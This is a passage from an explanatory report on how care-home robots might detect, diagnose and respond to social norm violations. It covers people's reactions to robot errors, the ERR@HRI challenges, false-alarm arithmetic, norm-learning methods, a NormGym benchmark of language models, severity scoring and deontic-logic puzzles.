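The two columns have different denominators, so readers can't compare them directly. The initial reaction to an error lasted about nine seconds, whereas an interaction lasted more than five minutes and gave people far longer to smile. Per minute, smiling was probably much more common after errors. But a detector that treated every smile as a sign of an error would still have raised at least one false alarm in 62% of the interactions. Grimacing, freezing and helping were much more specific to errors, but each occurred after fewer than half of the errors.

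The same table in the paper is also inconsistent, because it lists talking to the group after 51% of errors but talking of any kind after only 49%. Other figures in the paper suggest that the 49% is too low. Groups volunteered spoken information about 95.65% of the errors they saw, and people on their own did so for 15%. These percentages fit 22 of 23 errors and 3 of 20, or 25 of 43 (58%) overall. The total may be lower because the table counts only speech in the first reaction, but that would not explain why the total is smaller than one of its parts.

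Groups were more informative than people on their own, but also more distracting. They volunteered 2.81 useful sentences a minute, compared with 0.20 from individuals, but also produced 4.18 sentences a minute that had nothing to do with the robot or its task.

People reacted again to 14 of the 22 errors the robot didn't correct, and 9 of those later reactions were more explicit. One participant said "Oh no" when the robot dropped a capsule, and later explained that the machine wouldn't brew without it. Waiting can therefore give the robot a clearer signal. The robot can reasonably wait after a missed greeting, but not while it is reading out a diagnosis.

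People also reacted to correct behaviour. Three of the seven repeat customers responded visibly when the robot managed a step it had failed at before, and one gave it a thumbs up. Others took the robot's normal behaviour for an error, for example when it used two cups to keep the coffee from burning their hands. A detector of robot errors should ignore such complaints because the robot worked as designed. But if enough people object to something the robot does by design, the designer may have overlooked a norm, so a detector of norm violations shouldn't dismiss the complaints so quickly.

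### The ERR@HRI challenges

The ERR@HRI challenges of 2024, 2025 and 2026 invited teams to train programs on shared recordings of people's reactions to failures. Each time, the organisers supplied a baseline, a fairly simple program for the teams to beat.

Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues (2024), in *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge*, used 89 sessions in which a robot coach led 23 employees through well-being exercises at their workplace. Annotators marked the robot's mistakes, moments when the user seemed uncomfortable, and "ruptures", meaning either or both. The baseline detected mistakes with 71% accuracy. A program that never reported a mistake would have scored higher, at about 83%, because mistakes filled only 17% of the test recordings.

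A fairer measure is the F1 score, which is high only if a program catches most errors and most of its alarms are correct. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "error" and "no error". The baselines scored 0.54 for mistakes, 0.57 for discomfort and 0.42 for ruptures, which Spitale and colleagues describe as slightly above chance.

*ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025) labelled errors in nearly 16 hours of conversations between 42 people and either a social robot or a voice assistant. It marked an error "from the system perspective" when the robot departed from its design, such as by interrupting the user, and an error "from the user perspective" when the user visibly tried to interrupt and correct the robot. The second label therefore leaves out cases where a user was dissatisfied but said nothing.

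| | System perspective | User perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Three-second windows containing an error | 11.35% | 3.33% |
| Accuracy of the baseline | 83% | 97% |
| Errors caught | 39.5% | 29.0% |
| False alarms in the test | 163 | 97 |

The percentages of errors caught are consistent with 34 of 86 errors for the first baseline and 9 of 31 for the second. If those counts are right, only 17% of the first baseline's alarms were correct, and only 8% of the second's, despite the second's accuracy of 97%. The paper gives the second baseline's overall F1 score as 0.29 in the text and 0.13 in a table. The counts support the table, since nine errors caught, 22 missed and 97 false alarms give 0.13.

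*ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) added signals that come before a failure. It provided two sets of webcam recordings of people watching short videos. In the first, 45 people reacted to videos of robots and humans, most of which contained a failure. In the second, 29 people watched videos that stopped before the outcome and predicted whether things would end well or badly. Teams had to infer each person's prediction from their face.

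If a program could do this reliably, a care-home robot might detect a nurse wincing as it approached two people talking, and stop before it passed between them. However, the label records what the viewer expected to happen rather than what did happen, so a program trained on it would learn to recognise worry, whether or not the worry was justified.

The 2026 baselines did little better than guessing. For reactions to failures, macro F1 was 0.502. The program mostly answered "failure", which was usually correct on the test set because 87% of the clips showed one, but would raise many false alarms in a building where failures are rare. For predictions, the area under the curve (AUC) was 0.564. AUC is the chance that the program scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.

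Three teams submitted results in 2024, two in 2025 and three in 2026. Both 2025 teams beat the baselines, and each 2026 team beat at least one baseline. None of the three papers reports the teams' scores, so the baselines give only a lower limit on what current programs can do.

### From robot errors to norm violations

Most of this research trains programs to detect robot errors, and a program that recognises the reaction to a dropped cup may not recognise the reaction to an indiscretion. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier detector by Trung and colleagues that used people's head and shoulder movements to recognise a Nao robot's failures. The detector worked less well when the robot violated social norms, and with people it hadn't been trained on. Some participants hadn't regarded the staged violations as violations.

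On the other hand, people usually can't see whether a robot's odd behaviour has a technical cause. *Helping or watching it happen*, a study of robot failures in a turn-taking game, argues that participants judge the robot by what they know of social situations because they don't know the technical causes. The ERR@HRI labels also include interrupting, which many communities treat as a norm violation. Detectors of conversational errors may therefore transfer fairly well to violations of conversational norms.

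Facial reactions are less likely to help the robot detect violations of the care home's other norms, and they may help least with the strongest ones. When the robot cuts between two residents, both are in front of its camera. At night, the people it disturbs are behind bedroom doors. When medicine is late, the resident waiting for it may be on another floor. When the robot discloses a resident's information to a visitor, it can see the visitor, but the resident it has wronged isn't there.

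To test whether a detector transfers, an assessor could have the robot commit a few harmless violations of each norm in front of people who have agreed to take part. The test should also include unusual but permitted behaviour, such as a loud beep at 15:00, because otherwise a detector that only recognises surprise would pass.

### Why most alarms can be false

Violations are rare compared with all the moments in which nothing goes wrong, so even a fairly good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 2% of moments contain a violation. The detector catches 80% of these, but also raises an alarm in 10% of the other moments. Out of 10,000 moments:

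| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| No violation | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

Of 1,140 alarms, 160 (14%) are correct. If each moment lasts three seconds, 10,000 moments take a little over eight hours, and the robot raises about two false alarms a minute.

Catching more violations would do very little to make the detector's alarms more reliable. Even if it caught all 200, only 17% of its alarms would be correct. Reducing false alarms from 10% to 1% of ordinary moments would help much more, and 62% of alarms would then be correct.

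The robot can also combine evidence. This detector is eight times as likely to raise an alarm during a violation (80%) as at other times (10%), so an alarm multiplies the odds of a violation by eight. The odds start at 2 to 98, or about 0.02. One alarm raises them to 0.16, which is the 14% probability given above, and a second, independent alarm would raise them to 1.3, a probability of 57%.

People's reactions in a group are seldom independent. Stiber and colleagues observed that one group member's reaction could set off others, so three people laughing together may be little more evidence of a violation than one person laughing.

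The self-check is a better complement to this detector because it uses different information. In the earlier example of night noise, neither source alone would have made a violation likely, but together they do. The robot's measurements and its usual noise level gave a 29% chance of a violation. If a nurse's frown triggers this detector, the odds rise from 0.41 to 3.3, and the probability rises to 77%.

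### When an alarm should stop the robot

Whether 14% is enough for the robot to stop depends on the harm from each kind of mistake. The robot should use the same rule as for reporting a violation after a self-check, and stop when the probability of a violation is above F/(F + M). Here F is the harm from stopping for a false alarm, and M is the harm from carrying on during a real violation.

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 20 times as harmful, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.048. An alarm with a 14% chance of being right should therefore stop the robot if the norm is serious enough that M/F exceeds 0.86/0.14, or about 6, but not if the norm is milder.

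A care-home robot might log a possible missed greeting and carry on, but stop mid-sentence if a visitor looks startled while it is talking about a resident. The pause does little harm if something else startled the visitor.

This example assumes the same 2% base rate for both norms, but serious violations may be much rarer. If the robot disclosed a diagnosis in only one moment in 10,000, an alarm from the same detector would be right about 0.08% of the time. Stopping would be worthwhile only if a miss were at least about 1,250 times as harmful as a false alarm. The designer can raise the base rate by having the robot look for this violation only when it could occur, such as while the robot is talking to a visitor about a resident.

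F also depends on what the robot is doing. A two-second halt in an empty corridor harms nobody, but repeated halts on the way to a resident who needs insulin could make the robot violate a stronger norm. If staff learn that nine out of ten stops are pointless, they may ignore the robot or switch the detector off. The harm per false alarm then grows with the number of false alarms, so a threshold calculated for one alarm at a time will be too low.

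### Avoidance, complaints and disuse

Some reactions come long after the robot has left. A resident who dislikes the robot's interruptions may start closing her door when she hears it coming. A resident's daughter may learn of a disclosure from a neighbour weeks later, and only then complain. These delayed reactions are especially important for norms with a long time horizon, because the person harmed often isn't present when the violation happens.

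People's reactions are also ambiguous. Five of the coffee robot's seven repeat customers stopped filming it, and three paid less attention to it, for instance by walking away while it worked. They may have grown tired of it or trusted it enough to leave it alone. Seven people are too few to tell. Stiber and colleagues also analysed only completed orders. People began more than 47 interactions and completed 39, so the data exclude those who approached the robot and left without ordering. Measuring disuse only among current users will miss the people who gave up.

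A care home could track slow signals by recording how often each resident accepts a delivery, asks for the robot or sends it away. Suppose a resident normally uses the robot on four days out of five. If her choices on different days are independent, she would go a whole week without using it by chance only about once in 78,000 weeks. Such a week is good evidence that something has changed, but she may be ill or have a visitor staying. Someone should ask her before the robot treats the change as a complaint.

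If deliveries fall on the corridor where the robot began using a new chime but not on the others, the chime is a more likely cause than the weather or the time of year. The comparison is weaker if residents on the next corridor can also hear the chime.

Complaints are more explicit, but they may never reach the robot's operator. For example, a pavement delivery robot might force a wheelchair user into the road. Its sensors detect her for a few seconds, and she may not know who runs it. She might complain to the city council or sign a petition, while the robot's records show a successful delivery. To learn from such cases, operators should put a contact number on the robot and ask the council to forward complaints.

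The number of complaints is a poor measure of the number of violations, because ten complaints might come from one organised group and a hundred people might be inconvenienced without complaining. A single detailed complaint can still reveal a missing norm. To investigate it, the home needs records of where the robot went and what it said, kept for at least as long as complaints usually take to arrive.

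### Silence and differences between people

People often notice a robot's mistake without showing it. Janssens and colleagues recorded 40 people in a total of 240 conversations about recipes with Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. The robot sometimes interrupted, made irrelevant comments, or gave too much or too little information. After each exchange, the person used a button to report whether the robot's remark seemed mistaken or inappropriate. People reported a problem in 27.2% of about 2,600 exchanges.

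The researchers' best program identified these exchanges from people's faces with an AUC of 0.48, no better than guessing. A program of the same type scored 0.78 on clips of people who were obviously confused, which suggests that the method could detect a clear expression. Seventeen human raters then watched 20 of the exchanges without sound and classified 56% correctly. Always answering "no mistake" would have scored 70%, because 14 of the 20 contained no reported mistake.

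This result may differ from the 42 reactions to 43 coffee-robot errors because a missing cup has immediate consequences, whereas an irrelevant remark about a recipe has none, and because the coders of the coffee study knew when to look. The button may also have made other feedback seem unnecessary, and the raters couldn't hear what anyone said. The experiment shows that a calm face is poor evidence that the robot behaved well, but it doesn't rule out robots learning from reactions in conversation.

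Politeness may make silence more common in a care home. A resident who depends on the staff may not want to seem ungrateful, and a visitor may not want to make a fuss. Janssens and colleagues suggest that designers prompt people for feedback where they need it. The robot could occasionally ask, "Was that a bad moment?" Residents may find it easier to be honest with a relative or an independent advocate than with the robot or its operator.

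People also differ in how they react. *Why the face?* (Parreira, Bremers and colleagues, 2025) used a neck-worn camera to record people's faces from below the chin. A detector trained on these recordings did better than standard methods using facial-analysis software or video, and generalised especially well to new data from the same person. A care-home robot meets the same residents every day, so it could learn how each of them usually reacts. With visitors, it would have to interpret the reactions of people it had no earlier data on, as programs must in the ERR@HRI challenges.

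Parkinson's disease can reduce facial expression, so a detector may mistake a resident's annoyance for calm. A resident with dementia may seem distressed for reasons unrelated to the robot. The participants in the two experiments on staged norm violations averaged about 23 years old, so the results may not apply to people in their eighties.

Culture and language also matter, but these studies show little about how. Lawrence acknowledges that participants' cultural backgrounds may have affected their responses. In the coffee study, nine of the 39 interactions included speech in a language other than English. The researchers could transcribe most of it only because it was in Chinese, which they could handle. A robot that understood only English would have missed some of the most informative reactions. A home should therefore test its detector with the people who live and work there, and count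 misses and false alarms separately for each group.

### The privacy cost of watching faces

A robot that looks for disapproval has to observe people who merely share a corridor with it. The coffee study limited this by marking the recording area with tape, putting up signs and asking for consent on the touch screen. The camera that detected approaching people stored no video. These measures would be harder to copy in a care home, where residents can't avoid the corridor outside their rooms and some can't give informed consent.

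In the study behind the 2024 challenge, 43 employees met the robot coach, and 23 of them agreed to share their data, but only in processed form. The 2025 challenge also released measurements of faces, voices and speech instead of the recordings. In 2026, Parreira and colleagues released raw video of identifiable faces so that programs could learn directly from the images. Teams had to sign an agreement to keep the recordings secure and not redistribute them. That agreement protects research volunteers, but it would not justify filming residents all day.

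Processed data can still be sensitive. A record that a resident grimaced whenever the robot mentioned her son reveals something private even without a picture. Conversation within groups gave the coffee robot's researchers their most useful information, but recording speech is riskier still, because nurses talking to each other may be discussing diagnoses. A robot that recorded them to check whether it was being discreet would create a new store of confidential information.

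The home can reduce the risk by processing video on the robot, deleting it within seconds, and keeping only the time, the robot's action and the strength of the alarm. It can turn the detector off in bedrooms and bathrooms, and let residents refuse to have their faces analysed and still receive deliveries. Since faces reveal little about disclosures or late medicine, the home can detect those violations from the robot's speech and delivery logs, and use the camera only for violations such as cutting between two people talking.

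## Working out which norm was broken and how badly

A frown or a gasp is evidence that something is wrong, but it doesn't identify the cause. Suppose the care-home robot rolls through the lounge at 15:00 with a squeaking wheel and passes close to a resident's chair, and she covers her ears. There are at least five possible explanations:

- The robot broke a norm it knows. She was talking to the man in the next chair, and the robot drove between them.
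- The robot broke a norm it doesn't know. Several residents nap in the lounge after lunch and everyone keeps quiet for them, but nobody told the robot.
- She has a personal preference. She hates squeaks, but nobody in the home demands quiet in the afternoon.
- The robot surprised her, because she hadn't seen it coming.
- Her reaction has nothing to do with the robot. Her hearing aid has started to whistle.

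If the robot mistakes one person's preference for a norm, it will restrict itself needlessly around everyone else. The opposite mistake, treating a norm as her preference, will lead it to avoid her chair but go on waking the others.

### Weighing the possible causes

The robot can compare causes with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each cause by the chance of seeing this reaction if that cause were the true one, and then divides by the total. The numbers here are invented:

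| Cause | Prior | Chance of covering her ears | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too loud | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Too close | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Unrelated to the robot | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

"Unrelated" started as the most probable cause, but people seldom cover their ears for no audible reason, so the gesture makes that cause less likely. A frown would be much less informative. If the probability of a frown were 0.3 when the robot is too loud, 0.3 when it is too close and 0.05 when the cause is unrelated, seeing one would raise the probability of "too loud" to only 0.51 and "too close" to 0.34.

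The result also depends on knowing the person. If her hearing aid often whistles, the chance of an unrelated reaction might be 0.2 instead of 0.02, which lowers the probability of "too loud" to 0.58.

Even at 0.88, the robot has established only that the noise probably caused the reaction. The noise could have broken a norm, offended one person's taste or startled her. The best clue is how residents react to similar noise from somebody else. If they hush a visitor whose phone rings, they expect quiet from people too, so there is a norm. If the others keep chatting while she covers her ears, a preference is more likely. If she ignores the squeak when the robot comes back, it probably just startled her.

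A delayed reaction makes it harder to work out which norm the robot broke and how badly, because every action since the violation becomes another possible cause. Suppose the robot does something near people every ten seconds, for eight hours a day. A gasp within ten seconds leaves one possible cause, a frown that could be about anything in the last ten minutes leaves 60, and a complaint about the past week leaves 20,160. The robot may also have offended someone by failing to act, which adds every greeting and delivery it missed.

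Late reactions tend to be verbal, which can make up for the delay. If a daughter complains that the robot revealed her mother's diagnosis, she has already said which norm was broken, and the home only has to find the conversation in which it happened.

### Four kinds of evidence for a norm

If no known norm explains a reaction, the robot needs evidence about norms it hasn't learned. Malle and colleagues group the evidence people use to learn norms into four kinds.

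| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, such as a sign or a request | The norm itself, and its strength if the wording is graded | Most norms, since people rarely state them, and usually part of the context |
| Behaviour | What most people do | Most prohibitions, and the difference between a norm and a wish |
| Consequences of behaviour | Whether people bear a cost, or benefit others, by acting as they do | Anything that depends on goals and alternatives the robot can't work out |
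| Approval or disapproval | That someone broke a norm, and roughly how strong it is | Norms that nobody breaks, and most norms that people simply obey |

The first two kinds are easy to misread. On a hot beach, many people eat ice cream and many people queue for it, but only queuing is a norm. Malle and colleagues suggest that behaviour is more likely to follow a norm if it is uniform and goes against what the person would prefer. People queue in much the same way but eat in many different ways, and everyone in the queue would rather be served at once. Norms also depend on roles, so a robot that learned classroom norms by watching the pupils would wrongly classify the teacher's behaviour as a violation.

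A robot learns little about prohibitions from watching people comply with them, because all it sees is that nobody does the forbidden act. It will probably never hear a nurse tell a visitor a patient's diagnosis or recite a train timetable, and its recordings don't show that the first is forbidden and the second is merely pointless.

When people don't do something they had a reason to do, that is some evidence of a norm against it. Suppose the shortest way to the kitchen runs between two people talking, and half of all passers-by would take it if there were no norm. The chance that 12 people in a row would then walk round is 1 in 4,096. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues describe a method by Oren and Meneguzzi that applies this idea by looking for states that other agents avoid or always reach. But the robot has to work out where people are going, and applying the method to confidentiality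 would mean recording the moments when visitors ask about other residents.

### Inferring a prohibition from sanctions

Disapproval avoids the problem of invisible compliance because it marks the moment when somebody broke a norm. Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2013), in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, built a method on this, and tested it on software agents in a simulated park. The agents could move, eat and drop litter, and some of them punished others by yelling or shaking their heads. An agent finds a norm in four steps:

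1. It records what the agents around it do.
2. When one agent sanctions another, it retrieves the last few actions of the sanctioned agent.
3. It calculates how many of these short records contain each action or sequence of actions, and keeps those above a threshold as candidate norms.
4. It asks another agent whether each candidate really is a norm.

In the worked example, an observer has ten records of three actions each. All ten contain both eating and littering, and four contain moving. The threshold is 50%, so moving drops out. Eating and littering remain, as do the sequences "eat, then litter" (100%) and "litter, then eat" (50%). The observer has to ask whether the offence was eating or littering, because everyone who littered had also eaten.

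If a robot also counted the actions that nobody punished, it could often tell which of two actions had drawn the sanctions without asking. Suppose it had seen 200 meals and 20 cases of littering, and ten of each came shortly before a sanction. Then a sanction followed 50% of the litterings but only 5% of the meals, which points clearly to littering. The method discards this information because it uses only what happened just before each sanction.

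In one simulation, four of the 100 agents were punishers. When agents could ask anyone who already knew the norm, all of them had identified it by the seventh round. When they could ask only a punisher, it took until the 91st. The first method is faster because each agent that learns the norm can confirm it to others. In a real building, a false rumour about a norm could spread just as quickly.

Some assumptions would cause trouble in a care home. One is that the agents recognise every sanction correctly, whereas real detectors raise many false alarms. If most of the sanctions a robot detected were false, the most common action before them would be whatever the robot does most often. Another assumption is that sanctions come soon after the offence. Savarimuthu and colleagues give the example of a speeding ticket that arrives two days later, when the agent may no longer have the offence in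 its memory.

The third assumption is the most dangerous. Agents delete a norm when they stop seeing sanctions for breaking it. In one simulated society, both norms had vanished about 100 rounds after the last punisher left. If all the staff were discreet, a robot built this way might drop the confidentiality norm because it never saw anyone sanctioned for a breach.

### A missing norm or a missing fact

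Sometimes a robot has the right norm but is wrong about a fact. If someone stops it from throwing away a mug, the mug may belong to somebody, or the robot may lack one of the home's rules about mugs. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a system that tries to tell these cases apart.

It stores each norm as a rule, such as "do not throw away an object if anyone owns it", and stores ownership as a probability. When a person forbids an action, it updates that probability:

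P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) / P(forbidden)

Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.3 to someone owning the mug. If ownership is the only reason it knows for not throwing things away, being stopped raises that probability to 1. If there is also a 0.2 chance that another rule protects an unowned mug, the probability that throwing it away is forbidden is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, and being stopped raises the probability of ownership only to 0.3 / 0.44 ≈ 0.68. So a robot that knows few rules will be too confident about which one it broke.

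The system looks for a new rule if more than 10% of the permissions people have given it conflict with what its rules predict. Otherwise, it keeps its rules and revises its beliefs about ownership. Tan and colleagues call this a heuristic, chosen because they had no principled way to say in advance how probable each rule was. It suits norms of similar strength. In a care home, however, a single objection to a disclosure should start a search for a missing rule, even if it is only one of 100 instructions.

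Tan and colleagues tested the system in simulations with 20 coloured blocks and three owners. When the system knew who owned each block and which actions people allowed on it, the rules it learned were 99.5% accurate. When it knew the permissions for only a quarter of the blocks and was uncertain about ownership, accuracy fell to 76.1%, compared with 58.3% for assuming that everything is allowed. In a task where it had to throw away everything it was allowed to, it made 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 15 without learning.

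In a second task, collecting blocks, the system's rules were 97.5% accurate but its beliefs about ownership were only 34.4% accurate. The only ownership rule in that task protected one owner's blocks, so the researchers told the system who owned a block only when it was one of those. An assessor therefore can't infer from a robot's good behaviour that it understood why people had corrected it. Tan and colleagues also report that the system correctly infers ownership from prohibitions alone, but they give no figures, so there is little evidence of how well it does this.

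They demonstrated the system on Baxter, a robot with two arms. When a man said "No Baxter, that's mine!", the robot left the object alone, along with the other red objects, which it correctly predicted were also his. Later, a second man asked it to throw away something it had attributed to the first. It refused, but obeyed once he claimed the object as his own. A care home would need a stricter check, or any visitor could obtain a resident's diagnosis by claiming to be her son.

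Both of these systems need a set of possible norms to choose from. Cranefield and Dhiman (2021), in *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, point out that many methods require someone to list the possible norms in advance. They instead wrote a grammar that can generate many norms and had a program search it at random, favouring norms that fit the observations. The method worked in a simulated task with a robot arm.

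### Norms that no model could know already

A language model could propose explanations without a list, but it may draw them from norms in its training data. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in *NormGym* by inventing 50 arbitrary norms. The four families of norms cover where one may go, how or when one may act, how to queue, and who may use a shared resource. For example, a norm might require people to queue in a zigzag or leave through a particular door.

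The model controls a newcomer on a grid that represents a place such as a café or a post office, and a program controls the other agents. Whenever anyone breaks the hidden norm, a red X appears on them for one step. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm while pursuing its own goals. It then has to reach new goals using its final guess, without further learning. A test episode counts as a success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without breaking the norm.

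| | Success in the same place | Success in a new place | Goals reached in the same place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human attempt | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about twice as often when told the norm, so most of its failures came from not working out the norm. The four smaller open models succeeded in at most 4% of episodes. The human figure is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues report the best of about four attempts at each norm. Fifty participants each tried two norms from a set of 25.

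The models learned mainly from their own violations. Their guesses improved less after they saw others punished, and hardly at all after they saw others act without being punished. At one point, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that it had to keep its distance from agents of another group. It then saw other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without being punished, but kept its guess until it was punished itself. Human participants said they had relied mostly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

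This pattern would be harmful in a care home, where a robot that learns only from its own violations has to disclose a diagnosis before it learns not to. When Li and colleagues trained a small model on some norms and tested it on others from the same family, its success rate rose from 0% to 13.7% at best, but it still learned almost nothing from what others did.

In some ways the test is easier than real life, because the norms never change and every sanction is public, immediate and correct. But it is also harder, because its norms are more arbitrary than most real ones and the newcomer, which can only move or wait, can't ask anyone what it did wrong.

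### Estimating severity

Once the robot has identified the norm that was probably broken, it can judge how bad the violation was. The home could give points for the norm's strength, the harm done, the duration, and whether the robot acted deliberately or carried on after someone objected. In this invented scheme, strength adds 1 point for the two mildest words on each side of Malle's scale, 2 for the middle word and 3 for the two strongest. Harm adds 0 to 2 points, and duration adds 0 for up to a minute, 1 for longer and 2 if the effects last for days.

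| Violation | Strength | Harm | Duration | Deliberate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel squeaks for two seconds at night | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Robot cuts between two people talking | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Vitamin arrives a minute late | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Chime continues for ten minutes after a nurse objects, and a resident falls | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Robot tells a visitor a diagnosis | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 |

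The late vitamin scores higher than the interruption, although the delay harmed nobody and the interruption annoyed two people. Staff may well disagree with that ranking. The home should show them pairs of incidents, ask which was worse, and adjust the points until the ranking matches their answers.

If the robot isn't sure which norm it broke, it should report the worst plausible violation as well as the most probable one. For example, if a visitor flinches while the robot is talking about a resident, the visitor probably dislikes the volume, but the robot should still tell a nurse if there is a 10% chance that it disclosed private information.

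The table omits a useful clue, the strength of people's reactions. Brauer and Chaurand (2010), in *Descriptive norms, prescriptive norms, and social control*, asked 1,048 people in eight countries about 46 uncivil behaviours, from blowing one's nose loudly to damaging bus seats. People rated how deviant and how common each behaviour was, and how likely they were to express disapproval. They said they were more likely to react to behaviours they considered more deviant. Rarer behaviours also drew more disapproval, but this link disappeared once the analysis took deviance into account. Disapproval therefore seems to depend more on the strength of the norm than on how common the behaviour is.

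The link between deviance and disapproval didn't differ detectably between countries, but the overall level of disapproval did. People in Portugal, Spain and Italy said they would react more than people in the United States, England and Germany. Older people also said they would react more than younger people. This is another reason for the robot to learn how each resident usually reacts. Brauer and Chaurand asked people to imagine a young man as the offender, and 71.5% of their participants were students, so the figures may not carry over to residents and robots.

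Brauer and Chekroun (2005), in *The Relationship Between Perceived Violation of Social Norms and Social Control*, observed how bystanders reacted to staged norm violations. Actors covered a bus timetable with a poster, jumped a queue, dropped litter in an apartment building and in a park, and drew graffiti in a lift. The researchers recorded the reactions of 398 bystanders on a scale from no reaction, through an angry look and a polite comment, to an insult. They also asked 500 other people how deviant each act was and how much it affected them personally. Feeling personally affected predicted reactions better than deviance did.

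People can be much more likely to object to a violation when it happens in a place that belongs to them. Brauer and Chaurand reported that 79% of residents objected to litter in the entrance hall of their own building, but only 40% of bystanders objected to a similar offence, a bottle thrown into the bushes of a park.

The loudest reaction therefore need not mark the worst violation. A resident may shout just because the robot blocks her television for a moment. The bystander's circumstances matter too:

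- The presence of other people can inhibit a reaction, according to Chekroun and Brauer (2002).
- Mentally occupied people said they would use less effective forms of disapproval, in a study by Fonseca et al. (2013). The most effective form was a polite remark, so a nurse who snaps at the robot while counting tablets may be busy rather than outraged.
- People said they would more readily criticise a member of their own group, as Nugier, Chekroun and colleagues (2009) found in *Group membership influences social control of perpetrators of uncivil behaviors*. None of these studies tested whether people treat a robot as an outsider.

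A strong reaction is a good reason to check whether the robot has underestimated the harm, but a weak reaction does not justify lowering the score.

### When to ask

The robot should ask about a reaction when the answer could change what it does and the expected harm from guessing is greater than the harm from asking. Let p be the probability of its leading explanation, C the harm from acting on a wrong one, and Q the harm from asking. If the answer will be reliable, asking is worthwhile when (1 − p) × C is greater than Q. In the lounge, p was 0.88, so asking is worthwhile only if a wrong guess would do at least 8.5 times as much harm as asking. With the whistling hearing aid, p was 0.58, and 2.4 times as much is enough.

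Asking people about a possible violation interrupts them, and at night it makes noise. A robot that asked about every false alarm from the detector described earlier would ask roughly 120 questions an hour. A question can also repeat the violation. Asking "Were you upset that I mentioned your father's dementia?" would reveal the dementia to everyone within earshot. The robot should put such a question to a nurse in private.

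A specific question is easier to answer than an open one. "Should I be quieter in here?" needs only a yes or no, whereas "What did I do wrong?" leaves an annoyed person to work out the problem for the robot. Savarimuthu and colleagues have their agents narrow down the candidate norms before asking, so that they can ask a precise question and are harder to mislead than an agent that asks for a list of all the norms. But a polite resident may say yes to whatever the robot suggests, so the robot should sometimes offer two explanations and let her choose.

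One person's answer isn't enough to establish a norm. If the resident says the squeak bothers her, the robot can ask her and a few of the others whether it should be quiet around everyone. If only she minds, the robot has learned her preference, which it can respect without treating it as a rule for the whole lounge.

Sometimes the robot doesn't need an answer. Oiling the wheel and leaving more room around the chair would deal with both "too loud" and "too close", though the robot wouldn't learn which had bothered her. But it shouldn't experiment with strong norms. Malle and colleagues warn against letting robots learn by trial and error among people, and a robot that isn't sure whether it may mention a resident's illness should stay silent until a nurse has answered.

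## Responding to a violation at once

Once a robot has good evidence that it broke a norm, and some idea of how bad the violation was, it can respond in six steps:

1. Stop, if continuing does harm.
2. Undo as much as possible.
3. Acknowledge the violation to the people it affected.
4. Explain briefly what happened.
5. Say what will change.
6. Report a serious violation to a responsible person.

The robot should act before it speaks, because harm often grows with time. If it is playing its chime outside a bedroom at 03:00, it should first switch the chime off. "Stop" means ending the harm, which may require the robot to keep moving. A robot that halts between two people who are talking is still in their way, so it should leave by the shorter route. The report comes last because the other steps usually take only seconds, but if someone is in danger, the robot should call for help first.

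Few violations need all six steps. If the robot forgets to greet a nurse who is still in the corridor, it can simply greet her. Using the severity points described earlier, the home might have the robot immediately report any violation that scores 5 or more and log the rest.

### Norms for after a violation

"If the medicine is late, apologise" is a contrary-to-duty norm, because it applies only once the robot has broken another norm. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, we have such norms because most people neglect a duty from time to time, and what they do next still matters.

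Ribino and Lodato, of the Italian research institute ICAR-CNR, describe a robot on its way to collect a packet from a post office. One of its norms is to say "I'm sorry" if it bumps into someone. A collision triggers the norm, and the program adds an apology to the robot's plan.

These norms are harder to express in logic than they look. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed this in 1963 with a puzzle about a man called Jones, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* sets out in four sentences:

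1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

All four statements can be true together, but in standard deontic logic the first two imply that Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming, and the last two imply that he ought not to.

A care-home robot with a late delivery can run into the same problem. Let O mean "it ought to be that", k "the robot keeps its promise" and a "the robot apologises". The home's rules and the facts are then:

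- O k
- O(k → ¬a), since a punctual robot has nothing to apologise for
- ¬k → O a
- ¬k

The first two lines give O ¬a and the last two give O a, so the robot ought to apologise and ought not to. Allowing obligations to conflict doesn't solve this, because the usual logics then imply that everything is obligatory. These logics also imply that the robot ought to keep its promise and apologise for breaking it, which logicians call the "pragmatic oddity".

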